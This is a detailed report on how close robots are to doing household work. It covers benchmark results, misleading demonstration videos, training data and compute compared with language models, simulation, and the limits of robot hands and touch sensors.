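Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that picks goods as different as books and bags of sweets, works at close to human speed and calls for a person when it can't handle an item. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that robots in such warehouses succeed more than 99 per cent of the time. Robots can be this reliable in a warehouse because its owner can design the space around them and keep people out.

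Among household tasks, laundry and tidying came closest to real use. Robots from the company Physical Intelligence folded T-shirts and shorts correctly 95 per cent of the time and harder items such as jeans 75 per cent of the time. They also folded 50 unfamiliar items in an unfamiliar home. An inside-out T-shirt took them about twenty times as long as it takes a person. DYNA Robotics' machines folded more than 200,000 towels for commercial clients in three months, and 99 per cent were good enough, but towels are far more uniform than a family's clothes.

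Cooking, furniture assembly and PC cabling were much further off. Robots had made an omelette and a peanut butter sandwich, but no general-purpose robot had made pasta or a salad, or learned a new recipe from a few examples. The best furniture robot could position one type of plank while a person drove in the screws. Robots could plug rigid connectors into exposed ports, taking 27 seconds each in one experiment, but no one had tested them on wiring the cramped inside of a computer.

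Rivière and Denain concluded that transfer is the main bottleneck. Most robots they reviewed had trained on the particular task and setting shown, and a household robot would be of little use if it needed retraining whenever its owner bought new pans. They considered speed less important because a robot can work while its owner is out, but a robot can still be too slow. If a person needed three hours to clean a house and cook dinner, a robot three times slower would take nine hours, which would just about satisfy Jim Fan's householder, but one ten times slower would take thirty hours.

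The ratings also combine the best performances of many different machines, which makes robots look closer to passing an embodied test than they are. The robot that picks warehouse goods can't fold laundry, and an embodied test requires one machine to do everything.

### The Robot Olympics

In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of everyday challenges for humanoid robots, such as using a key and turning a sock inside out. He then thought home robots were 15 years away, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Three months later, Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reported first solutions to many of the challenges. The company's robots opened a self-closing door and held it open while passing through, unlocked a lock, and washed a greasy pan. These were the hardest tasks in three of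 Holson's five categories.

On average, Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded in 52 per cent of attempts and got 72 per cent of the way through a task. The company had not tuned them for maximum reliability, so a higher success rate may have been possible. But a robot that succeeds 52 per cent of the time would complete five such tasks in a row only about 4 per cent of the time. To have a 90 per cent chance of finishing ten chores without a failure, it would have to succeed at each one 99 per cent of the time.

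Physical Intelligence also trained the robots separately for each task, using less than nine hours of new data in most cases. The results therefore show how quickly a robot can learn a chosen task, but provide little evidence of what it could do in an unfamiliar kitchen.

### Results since the review

Figure tested transfer much more directly. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its robots pick up toys, fold towels and make beds there, using a new model, Helix 2.5. The company had trained the model on these chores, but only with data from other places, and the toys, towels and bedding were also new to it. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that the robot had to complete the whole task, with up to a minute for each toy and three minutes for each towel, and that the attempt failed if a person had to step in for safety.

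The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts in blind evaluations, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). In the tidying task, one failure in a room of 14 toys spoiled the whole attempt, so if those attempts succeeded at the average rate, the robot must have dealt correctly with about 96 per cent of individual toys. The results are the company's own, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that they have had no independent peer review.

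*On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues at Apple, 2026) reports a much higher success rate on simpler tasks. The researchers connected Claude Opus 5.5, a general AI model, to a robot arm with a two-fingered gripper. With no demonstrations to learn from, the model looked through the cameras, wrote code to move the arm, checked the result and tried again. It succeeded in 104 of 108 trials on 12 tabletop tasks, such as nesting cups and sorting tools. Two specialist robot models, FLUX 3 Action and π0.5, succeeded in 49 and 30 trials, respectively.

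The comparison favoured the general model because it could restart the arm after a collision, whereas a specialist's trial ended if a collision stopped the arm. Without restarts, the general model still succeeded 94 times. But it was slow, taking 280 seconds on average in successful trials, and the arm spent 211 of those seconds waiting for the model to reason. Moving one cube to the left of a bowl took 94 seconds. Bagherieh and colleagues accept that the method is not yet practical.

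Their result weakens the case that transfer is the main bottleneck, at least for solid objects on a table. But none of the 12 tasks involved cloth or cables, and on 42 simulated two-arm tasks the same model succeeded only 26 per cent of the time without practice. The control software also matters a great deal. On a different simulated benchmark, Opus 5.5 scored 83 per cent with Apple's software, while another group using its own software reported 25 per cent on part of the same benchmark.

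Results were much worse in an outside test in November 2026 that gave general models a whole body to control. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, by Laurente-Ticong, describes how Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had nine of them operate a simulated humanoid. All nine steered it through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. None got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes in total. When they put a box on a shelf, the robot pressed it between its palms without closing its fingers. Robots trained specifically for dishwashers do better, so this test measures how well general models do without such training.

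Several companies have taken household robots out of the laboratory. A laundry robot running Physical Intelligence's software worked autonomously 92 per cent of the time at a commercial cleaner's, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). In Shenzhen, residents can hire a human cleaner and a robot together for three hours at about 149 yuan. HeadTopics' *China's X Square Robot Shifts Focus to Domestic Humanoid Assistants* (2026) describes the robots as somewhat slow and clumsy, and staff take over remotely when the robots get stuck. GigaAI, another Chinese company, put 100 robots into household trials. Shen and Du (2026), in *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials*, report that one served a simple breakfast of bread and microwaved chicken in under eight minutes in a model apartment.

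There is now a reasonable case for moving laundry up to pilot deployment. The case for tidying is weaker, because the paid services depend on people and Rivière and Denain rated only what robots do alone. None of these results would change the class of cooking, furniture assembly or PC cabling.

### How demonstrations mislead

Most of the public evidence about robots is video from the companies that make them, and editing can hide slowness and failure. Bedroom-tidying clips often run at up to ten times real speed. A robot that succeeds half the time will almost certainly produce at least one good clip in ten attempts. Long, uncut recordings are more informative. In an hour of continuous package sorting, a Figure robot was about 95 per cent accurate but four times slower than an average worker. Figure's chief executive, Adcock (2026), also released four hours of video from the 30 homes. In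 that video, folding four towels took more than five minutes, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).

Viewers also can't tell from a video whether a person is steering the robot. Rivière and Denain judged that NEO, a home robot made by 1X, did not appear to be autonomous when it watered plants. Remote help can be an open part of the product. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* explains that NEO's buyers can book a human expert to supervise unfamiliar jobs. But a video of such a job shows what the robot's body can do under human control, not what its software can do.

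Some demonstrations fall between honest and staged because they use the same objects the robot trained on. In Physical Intelligence's video, the robot turned the key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole, which led Rivière and Denain to suspect that it had trained on those locks. Small changes can matter more than viewers might expect. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* notes that robot models are usually more sensitive to the camera's position and the starting positions of the robot and objects than to lighting or background. A company can keep all of these constant while filming.

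Independent comparisons avoid some of these problems but have their own. In RoboArena, volunteers run pairs of robot models and report which did better. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams that signed up as evaluators often failed to complete their assigned comparisons. This could distort the rankings if they dropped the ones they disliked. The choice of tasks also changes the score. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index for 2026 found that robots fail about 88 per cent of household tasks. That is twice the failure rate in Figure's trials, which covered just three chores that the robots had trained for.

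### Tesla's driving software

In December 2025 Fan said that version 14 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) was the first AI to pass his physical Turing test. His reason, quoted in Global China EV's *NVIDIA Director calls Tesla FSD v14 first AI to pass*, was that after a day at work he could press a button and not be able to tell whether a neural network or a person was driving him home.

Fan's claim rests on one passenger's impression. He knew the software was driving because he had switched it on, and he made no blind comparison with human-driven journeys. The software also requires a person to supervise it. Rare dangerous mistakes can be measured only over a very large number of journeys, so a smooth ride is weak evidence that the car avoids them. The claim is plausible as a description of how the car feels to ride in, but nobody has run the test that would establish it.

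Even a proper pass would cover only one skill, driving. A driver controls the car through a steering wheel, two pedals and a few switches, and tries to keep it from touching anything. A robot that handles objects has to touch them and control how hard it presses. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. They add that navigation skills learned in simulation carry over to the real world more reliably than handling skills do. Driving is harder in one respect, because a mistake can kill someone. Even so, Waymo has more than 2,500 robotaxis in commercial service, while household robots remain in trials.

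### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is the observation that many tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines, and vice versa. Computers beat the world champions at chess and Go but still needed a person to move the pieces. Like Zador and colleagues, Physical Intelligence explains the paradox by pointing to evolution, which has had far longer to refine physical skills than abstract thought. The company adds that people therefore use their hands well without knowing how, and cannot write the skill down as a program.

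The evidence supports the observation, since language models have passed a short text test and no robot has come near passing an embodied one. It gives less support to the idea that evolutionary age determines the difficulty. Walking is far older than skilled use of the hands, so it should be harder for robots, but humanoids can now run and box while struggling with laundry. Wang Qian, chief executive of X Square Robot, attributes the difference to precision. He says a running robot deals with constant gravity, whereas an error of 0.1 millimetres can ruin a household task. Many chores don't require that much precision, and Figure accepted towels whose corners met to within about an inch, but position errors do matter much more in handling objects than in walking.

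Physical Intelligence also attributes the paradox to a shortage of data, because people rarely write down how to move an arm. Two experiments support this, since the differences in both came from training and not from better hands or motors. When the company trained an ordinary vision and language model on the Olympics tasks but left out its broad robot training, the model completed none of them. Figure's robots succeeded in 9 per cent of attempts without prior training on records of human behaviour, and in 56 per cent with it.

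Apple's experiment complicates the data explanation, because a general model given no robot demonstrations beat two specialist models trained on them. When a book lay too flat to grip, the general model pushed it to the edge of the table and gripped the overhanging part. Reasoning can evidently replace some practised skill when speed isn't required. But the arm in Apple's trials was idle for three-quarters of the time while the model worked out what to do, whereas a person can pick up a book without such deliberation.

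## Training robots: compute, data and simulation

On Epoch AI's trend lines, the largest models for handling objects with robots use about 1 per cent of the training compute of the largest AI models, and most use much less. Robot developers are short of recordings of physical work, which people have to make hour by hour. A lack of chips doesn't explain the gap, because many of the strongest robot models come from laboratories that also train far larger language models. Wearable recording devices, video of people and simulation are easing the data shortage. But learning from more data takes larger models and more compute, so compute could become the limit within a few years.

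### From camera to motors

A robot foundation model is a neural network trained on broad data and then adapted to control robots on particular tasks. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, which has learned from pictures and text to recognise objects and follow instructions. They attach a second network that produces movements and train the two together on recordings that pair camera images with the action taken at each moment.

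*EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of this kind that NVIDIA built for a two-armed robot with human-like hands. Suppose the robot has to open a bottle. Cameras on its head and wrists take pictures. The vision-language model converts these and the instruction "Unscrew the cap from the bottle" into a set of numbers that represents the scene and the goal, and a small extra network adds the current positions of the robot's joints. The action network then produces a chunk, a short sequence of future movements. For each step, it specifies how each wrist should move and turn, and the angles of all 22 joints in each hand. Control software converts the wrist movements into commands for the seven joints of each arm. The robot carries out the chunk, takes new pictures and starts again.

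The action network generates movements by flow matching. In training, the developers blend recorded movements with random numbers, and the network learns which changes lead back to the recording. To generate a movement, it starts from random numbers and adjusts them in steps until they form one plausible movement. A network that instead predicted the average of the many good ways to grasp a bottle might reach for a point between them.

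Zheng and colleagues trained the model in three stages. The first used 20,854 hours of video from cameras that people wore in homes, shops and workshops. Software estimated the positions of 21 points on each hand and calculated the matching robot joint angles, so each video became a record of what the robot would have had to do. The second stage used about 50 hours of people and 4 hours of robots doing similar tasks at matching tables. In the third, operators steered the robot through each test task 100 times, or 20 times for rolling up a shirt. The first stage ran on 256 of NVIDIA's GB200 chips, while Llama-3.1-405B was trained on up to 16,384 H100s.

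### Epoch AI's comparison

Epoch AI estimated the training compute of 26 models that had controlled real robots in handling tasks by July 2025. Some of them appear here beside Grok 4:

| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of Grok 4's |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-SayCan (Google) | August 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 0.5% |
| Helix (Figure) | February 2025 | 8.8 × 10²² | 0.02% |
| π0.5 (Physical Intelligence) | April 2025 | 6.1 × 10²² | 0.01% |
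| GR00T N1.5 (NVIDIA) | June 2025 | 5.8 × 10²³ | 0.1% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 100% |

None of these robot models reaches 1 per cent. The 1 per cent figure comes from comparing two trend lines in August 2025. The robot trend line was then at about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is higher than the figure for any robot model in the dataset released after 2022. The line is high partly because of two 2022 systems that used Google's large language model PaLM to choose a robot's next step.

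Even these totals overstate how much computing goes into learning to move, because Epoch AI counts all the training behind any parameter that affects the robot's actions, including the earlier training of the vision-language model. The largest amount of robot-specific training it found was about 10²³ FLOP, for GR00T N1.5, which is about a sixth of that model's total and one five-thousandth of Grok 4's. But the totals leave out computing used to generate training data, and Epoch AI omitted many systems, including Google's Gemini Robotics, because it could not estimate their compute well enough.

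Robot training runs have probably grown since then, although firm compute figures are lacking. NVIDIA trained GR00T N1.6 for 300,000 steps with 16,384 examples in each, or 4.9 billion examples in all. In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) connected an action network to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has 552 billion parameters. If that model took as much compute to train as DeepSeek-V3 did, ScaleVLA's total training compute, including the language model's, exceeds that of every robot model on Epoch AI's list. Counted the same way, Claude Opus 5.5 became a robot model with a full-sized training run when Apple's researchers had it control a robot arm. The gap in total compute has therefore narrowed or closed for some systems, but almost all of their training was on things other than controlling robots.

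Epoch AI concluded that compute doesn't seem to be holding robots back. It reasoned that laboratories with huge amounts of compute would have used more of it on robots if they had known how to use it well, and that scarce data and limited hardware probably stopped them. If these constraints eased, applying that compute to robots could bring rapid progress. This reasoning is indirect, and a company might also keep a robot model small because the model has to issue commands quickly or because language models earn more money.

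### Why physical data is scarce

Language models train mostly on text that people wrote for other purposes, so developers only had to collect it. Robots learn best from recordings that include both images and motor commands, which hardly anyone makes except to train robots. Most of these recordings come from teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot by hand while software records the camera images and the position of every motor. Teleoperation runs in real time, so one robot can yield at most 24 hours of data a day, as Sartor and Thompson (2024) point out in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*. Physical Intelligence used 176 successful examples, or about eight hours of data, to teach a robot to turn a sock inside out, according to Understanding AI (2026).

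An hour of robot data may also be less useful for training than its length suggests, for example if it shows the same towel on the same table as many earlier recordings. *Physical AI* (2026), a review of the field, notes that robot recordings are so similar that much of a dataset acts like repeated data.

Converting Llama's 15.6 trillion tokens into reading time shows the difference in scale. *The Scale of Robot Training* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2026) assumes 1.3 tokens per word and a reading speed of 300 words a minute. On those assumptions, the tokens amount to 12 trillion words and would take about 670 million hours to read.

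Several groups have published the size of their collections of physical data. *EgoDex* (2025), by Hoque, Huang and colleagues at Apple, used headsets to track people's hands. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) used recordings from nine types of robot, and *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) drew at least partly on hand-held grippers that people operate without a robot. The start-up Generalist AI described a much larger collection in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (November 2025).

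| Collection | Hours | Years without a break |
|---|---|---|
| Hoque and colleagues | 829 | 0.1 |
| *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* | About 20,000 | 2.3 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 20,854 | 2.4 |
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | Over 100,000 | 11 |
| Generalist AI, GEN-0 | 270,000 | 31 |
| Llama's text, at reading speed | 670 million | 76,000 |

Llama's text would take about 2,500 times as long to read as GEN-0's recordings would take to watch.

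### The 100,000-year data gap

The best-known version of this comparison is by Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at UC Berkeley. *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025) estimates that the text and images used to train a large vision-language model would take about 100,000 years to read and view. The largest teleoperated dataset reported at the time held about one year of data, which many people and robots had collected in just under a year. At that rate, Goldberg wrote, it would take 100,000 years to train a robot on as much data as ChatGPT.

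The first figure is reasonable, since Llama's text alone would take 76,000 years to read. The waiting time depends on a constant rate of collection, but the rate has changed. In November 2025, Generalist AI was adding more than 10,000 hours a week, or 59 years of recordings per year, although people made those recordings without robots. About 330,000 people steering robots for 2,000 hours each could produce as many hours in one year as Llama's text takes to read. At $20 an hour, their wages would come to $13 billion, less than Anthropic spent on computing in the first nine months of 2026. They would also need 330,000 robots and an enormous variety of tasks.

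Whether robots need that many hours is also uncertain. Reading time measures how long a person would take to read a text, which has no fixed relation to what a model learns from it. A twenty-year-old who can do housework has been awake for about 117,000 hours, less than half the length of GEN-0's recordings. People have the advantage of evolved bodies and brains, so their experience doesn't set a target for machines either. But their example does show that the 100,000-year figure reflects how inefficiently current models learn, and better training methods could reduce it.

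Goldberg presented the number as a problem to solve. He recommended combining learned models with conventional engineering so that robots can soon start on narrow jobs and collect data while doing paid work. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, has gathered 22 years' worth of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. That is far more than the single year in his comparison, but it covers little besides packages.

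### Recording people

GEN-0's 270,000 hours of training data came from people wearing low-cost devices as they worked. Generalist AI stated in April 2026 that the base models for GEN-0 and its successor, GEN-1, had trained on no robot data, though the 270,000 hours are often mistaken for it. Collecting data from wearable devices doesn't require a robot at every recording site, and people work faster with their own hands than when steering a machine.

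To measure the value of the data, Generalist AI trained versions of GEN-0 on different amounts of it, adapted each version to 16 sets of tasks, and tested how well it predicted the next action in recordings it had not seen. The error followed a power law,

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

where D is the number of recorded movements, and D_c and α are fitted constants. Each doubling of the data therefore cuts the error by the same percentage. Success rates on real robots also rose with more data, in comparisons where the evaluators did not know which version they were testing. Models with one billion parameters soon stopped improving, while those with six or seven billion continued to learn.

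The GEN-0 results show that a company can now quickly increase its supply of recordings. The company concluded from them that robotics is "no longer limited by data", which goes beyond the evidence. If more recordings still improve every task, a shortage of recordings is still limiting the models. The results are also the company's own, and *Physical AI* lists them as a blog post without peer review.

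The later models needed less new data for each task. GEN-1 trained on more than 500,000 hours of recordings and then about one hour of robot data per task. On the tasks Generalist AI reported, GEN-1 succeeded 99 per cent of the time on average, compared with 64 per cent for GEN-0 and 19 per cent for a model without the earlier training. In August 2026, Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reported 59 per cent success on ten simple tasks after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, with no further training. Another start-up, Skild AI, reported 66 per cent success on unfamiliar tasks when its model was given a video demonstration and 9 per cent when it was given instructions in words, according to DataNorth's *Skild AI launches S1*.

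NVIDIA's experiment used ordinary video, from which software has to infer the hand movements. Zheng and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of it and fitted the error in predicting hand movements as

L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln D

Zheng and colleagues define D as the number of hours, but the formula would then give a negative error beyond about 3,000 hours, which is impossible for a squared error. The formula makes sense if D is in thousands of hours. The error then falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000, and each doubling removes about 0.002. They saw no sign of diminishing returns, but a logarithmic formula implies them, because going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours reduces the error no more than going from 1,000 to 2,000. The trend must also level off eventually, since it would otherwise reach zero error at about 3 million hours.

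Performance on the real robot improved as the prediction error fell. The average score on five tasks, with credit for partial completion, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000. In a separate test, the model scored 0.88 at folding a shirt after one robot demonstration and 100 human ones. It failed at this task when the researchers left out either the large video collection or the second training stage, which included 4 hours of robot data. The model also did badly when they removed finger movements from the video data and kept only wrist movements.

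These results answer part of Goldberg's objection to video, that software can't recover finger movements from flat images precisely enough to be reliable. Large numbers of imprecise estimates proved useful for training, as long as a little accurate data followed. But the videos came from head-mounted cameras, while YouTube's 35,000 years of footage mostly shows hands from farther away. Video also doesn't record what the fingers feel.

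### Simulation and learned world models

A simulator calculates how a virtual robot and its surroundings would move. It can run thousands of copies at once, faster than real time, so the supply of data depends on computing power rather than human labour. Goldberg accepts that this works well for flying, walking and even backflips. Handling objects is harder to simulate because the result depends on tiny areas of contact, slight bending of materials and friction from microscopic roughness. A simulation can look perfect but get these details slightly wrong, so that a robot trained in it learns the wrong grip.

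To narrow the gap, NVIDIA and Skild AI are building faster and more accurate software for simulating how robots touch and grip solid objects. Skild AI already uses trial and error in simulation to improve its model's skills. Generalist AI trained GEN-1.5 without simulated data but found that the model could watch a simulated demonstration and then do the task with a real robot. This use of simulation may require less accuracy, because the demonstration only has to show what to do and the model can rely on real-world experience to handle contact.

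A learned world model replaces the simulator's hand-written physics with a neural network that predicts what will happen after an action. It can learn from video, including the video of people's hands that *Not All Actions Are Equal* (2026) surveys. Developers can use its predictions as training data or let a robot use them to compare possible actions before it moves. NVIDIA's Cosmos world models supplied training data for GR00T N1, and Epoch AI estimates that training the largest of them took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about thirty times the compute used for the robot-specific training of GR00T N1.5. A world model can be wrong about contact, since it has to infer forces from pictures.

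### Whether compute will become the limit

Almost all the evidence on scaling comes from developers testing their own models, including NVIDIA, Generalist AI and Xiaomi. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, also a developer's test of its own model, reported no levelling-off at 20,000 hours of data. *RoboJEPA* (2026) fitted a law relating compute to the accuracy of its own world model, and describes scaling laws in robotics as largely an open question.

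Sartor and Thompson, at the Technical University of Munich and MIT, made the main independent analysis. They searched 327 papers for experiments that varied data, model size or compute, and fitted a power law to the failure rate in each. At the median exponents, halving the failure rate takes 24 times as much data, 56 times as many parameters or 736 times as much compute. Models improved more slowly on unfamiliar tasks than on familiar ones. Only the analysis is independent, because the data came from results that developers had published, and many of the experiments had only three data points.

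Those exponents describe what happens when developers add data and change nothing else, so they are a poor guide to how fast robots will improve. Figure's robots failed in 44 per cent of attempts in unfamiliar homes, and according to the exponents, reducing that to 1 per cent would take nearly 40 million times as much data. Generalist AI reported a drop from 36 per cent to 1 per cent with only about twice as much data, but it had also changed its methods and let the robots learn from their own attempts.

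They also provide little evidence about compute. Sartor and Thompson found only one paper that varied compute, and its largest run used about 10¹⁹ FLOP, one ten-thousandth of the compute used in GR00T N1.5's robot-specific training.

Good evidence suggests that developers ran out of data before they ran out of computing power. When trained on 1,000 or 2,000 hours of video, NVIDIA's models began to memorise the recordings and stopped improving on new ones. Xiaomi's models did the same with 2,500 and 5,000 hours. More computing power would not have helped in either case. In 2025, Generalist AI had enough computing power to process 6.85 years of recordings a day. At that speed, it could have gone through GEN-1's 500,000 hours of recordings almost thirty times during the eight months it spent training GEN-1.5.

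But a larger dataset calls for a larger model, and compute depends on the product of the two. If both grow at the same rate, as Hoffmann and colleagues advised for language models, ten times the data needs a hundred times the compute. A study of 500,000 hours of driving, which *Physical AI* summarises, found that the best model size grew 1.5 times as fast as the data, so ten times the data needs about 300 times the compute. Under these two rules, robot-specific training would rise from 10²³ FLOP to Grok 4's level with only 30 to 70 times as much useful data. Generalist AI's collection nearly doubled in the five months between GEN-0 and GEN-1, and a collection that doubled every six months would grow that much in about three years. But nobody has established that either rule holds for robots handling objects.

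Compute can also make up for a lack of data. Yu and colleagues found that their 552-billion-parameter model succeeded 87.8 per cent of the time after 10 demonstrations, slightly better than a 2-billion-parameter model after 50. Compute already limits developers with large datasets. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* reports that accuracy improved as the model grew from 2 to 10 billion parameters, but its scaling tests used only about 20,000 of the more than 100,000 hours of data available because the computing budget was limited.

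## Robot bodies: hands, touch, motors and batteries

Robot bodies are already good enough for much housework, since people have cooked, cleaned and done laundry by operating them remotely. The hands are the weakest part. They have fewer working joints than human hands, feel less and wear out sooner. Problems with the hands have held up production of Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, for more than a year. Motors and batteries make humanoids heavy, expensive and dependent on a charger, and a full-sized one can injure people if it falls.

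### Hands

A human hand and wrist have about 27 degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving, according to The Information, while a whole robot arm with seven counts as agile. The most common robot hand, the parallel-jaw gripper, has one, because its two fingers only move together and apart. The second-generation Optimus hand had 11, Teslarati reports, and Honda's *Multi-Fingered Hand* has 16 powered joints, according to its specification.

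Extra joints need extra motors, and a hand has little room for them. In people, the strongest finger muscles sit in the forearm and pull on long tendons. Tesla copied this arrangement by moving all the hand's motors into the forearm. Droids' *the forearm is the new hand* explains that a lighter hand is easier to swing and stop. But the forearm became heavier, Electrek reports, and cables now have to pull the fingers as tendons do.

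Robot hands also need strong fingertips. Humanoids from the start-up Foundation can carry 45 pounds (20 kilograms), but The Information's source said that their hands could not pinch and unscrew a bottle cap. A heavy bag can hang from hooked fingers, whereas turning a cap depends on how hard the fingertips squeeze. If a cap 3 centimetres across needs 1 newton-metre to turn, and the friction coefficient between cap and fingers is 0.5, two fingertips must each press with about 67 newtons, the weight of nearly 7 kilograms. Honda's hand can press with 50 newtons at a fingertip for up to 150 seconds. Ridges on the cap or a third finger would lower the force required, so a hand that strong could barely manage the task.

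Robot hands wear out with use. *Mechanical Maintenance*, part of the manual for a tendon-driven hand, warns that the tendons stretch and need retightening, and that they fray where they run over pulleys. Honda reports that its hand completed more than 450,000 test cycles, 24,000 of them lifting a 5-kilogram weight. A robot that grasped something every ten seconds for eight hours a day would reach 450,000 grasps in about five months and 24,000 in just over eight days. The hand may last longer, since Honda doesn't report a point of failure. Human hands last for decades because skin and tendons repair themselves.

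Rodney Brooks wrote in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that nobody had made jointed fingers robust, strong and long-lived enough for industrial work. In Instrumental's *How Much Complexity Do Humanoid Hands Need for Manufacturing?*, Pras Velagapudi, chief technology officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, similarly calls the barrier "production-grade reliability at scale".

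Tesla has had trouble designing and assembling the hands for its Optimus robots. It planned to build at least 5,000 robots in 2025, then cut the target to 2,000, and even that soon looked doubtful, according to heise's *Optimus Bot* (2025). TrendForce's *Tesla Reportedly Scales Back Optimus Production as Hand Design Issues Stall Assembly* (2025) reports that problems with the hands stopped assembly for a time, and some nearly complete robots sat unused without hands or forearms. In April 2026, Elon Musk reportedly said that a patented hand with 22 degrees of freedom "ultimately didn't work", though the source, Basenor's *Tesla Optimus Gen 3 Hand Patents Revealed* (2026), is only a retailer's blog.

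By September 2026 Tesla was building about ten times as many Optimus robots as a few months earlier but still struggled to make them reliably, according to The Information's *Tesla's Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins*. TradingPedia's *Optimus Scale-Up Slows as Robotic Hands Limit Output* (2026) puts production at several hundred a week, against a goal of 1,000 by the end of the year. Workers still have to fit more than a hundred small parts in the hands and forearms manually because machines can't align some of them precisely enough, according to KultureGeek's *Tesla produit des centaines de robots Optimus par semaine*. Most finished robots stay with Tesla for testing and data collection, according to Tangermann's *Tesla Reportedly Can't Get the Hands to Work on Its Optimus Robot* (2026). The other three accounts repeat The Information's reporting, and Tesla has not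 confirmed the figures.

### Touch

About 17,000 nerve fibres carry touch signals from the palm side of each hand, and about 230,000 from the whole body, according to *Tactile innervation densities across the whole body* (Corniani and Saal, 2020). Many of these fibres branch to several receptors, so the hand has far more receptors than fibres. The fibres are densest at the fingertips, with up to 241 per square centimetre, compared with about 58 in the palm and 9 on the trunk, according to figures from the same review cited in *Data-driven design guide for vibrotactile display layouts by continuous mapping*. *Skin and Mechanoreceptor Contribution to Tactile Input for Perception* estimates that neighbouring fibres in the finger pad respond to areas of skin about a millimetre apart.

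The human hand has four kinds of touch nerve fibre. The most common, 43 per cent of the total, respond when the skin moves, for example when an object begins to slip. Another 25 per cent also respond to steady pressure and help people feel edges and texture. The rest respond mainly to stretching of the skin (19 per cent) or to vibration (up to 13 per cent).

Some robot sensors pick up much finer detail than skin does. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes Digit 360, an artificial fingertip, and the F-TAC Hand, which has sensors over most of its surface.

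| Hand or sensor | Area covered | Measuring points |
|---|---|---|
| Human hand | Whole palm side | 17,000 fibres, about 1 mm apart on the finger pads |
| Honda's hand | Fingers and palm | 288 channels, plus a force sensor in each fingertip |
| F-TAC Hand | 70% of the hand's surface | Detail down to 0.1 mm |
| Digit 360 | One fingertip | 8.3 million, with detail down to 0.007 mm |

Touch sensors also need to respond quickly and measure force, and *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) argues that no type of sensor matches skin on resolution, speed and force at once. The sensors with the highest resolution use a small camera to film a soft gel as it deforms, but they are bulky and usually take only 30 to 60 pictures a second. At 30 pictures a second, a glass that slips free falls about 5 millimetres between pictures. Pressure chips set in rubber respond faster but give a coarse picture and can't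 measure sideways force. Digit 360 combines several kinds of sensor to get round some of these limits and can detect vibrations of up to 10,000 cycles a second, but it covers only a fingertip. The soft surface that makes a sensor sensitive also wears out long before its electronics. Tesla reportedly plans to put the touch sensors in a replaceable glove, so that a broken sensor doesn't mean replacing the whole hand.

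Robots may not need all the sensitivity of skin. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* reports that a hand could turn objects without seeing them using sensors that detect only whether something is touching them, provided the sensors densely covered the palm and fingers. The same survey reports that in 600 trials the F-TAC Hand did significantly better with its touch sensors than without them. Hands with many sensors are not new. *Tactile Robotics* (2025) lists one from about 2002 with 624 sensing points, more than twice as many as Honda's.

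Without touch sensing, a robot hand is harder to control because a camera can't measure how hard the hand is pressing. A firm grip can look the same as one about to fail until the object moves. For example, a 300-gram glass weighs about 3 newtons. If the friction coefficient is 0.5, two fingers must each press with at least 3 newtons to hold it. If the glass is wet and the coefficient falls to 0.2, each must press with about 7.5 newtons.

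Learning suffers for the same reason. If two recordings show the same finger positions but one glass stayed up and the other fell, a network trained on the pictures can't learn why. In teleoperation, an operator who can't feel the object also gives clumsier demonstrations. Developers can't add touch to old recordings. A group at MIT has tried to capture it from the start by fixing a robot hand to a glove, about 10 centimetres from the wearer's own hand. The wearer moves the robot's fingers and feels some of the resistance they meet, while sensors on the robot hand record the contact.

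### Whether video is enough

Brooks, who has built robots for decades, including the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argues that humanoids will not learn dexterity from video. He accepts that neural networks have learned to recognise speech, label pictures and write text from large amounts of data, but argues that engineers first put each kind of data into a form that kept what mattered. Speech systems split sound into frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers had developed to preserve what listeners need. Image networks preserve which points in a picture are neighbours, and language models start from tokens. Nobody has a comparable technology for recording, storing and replaying touch.

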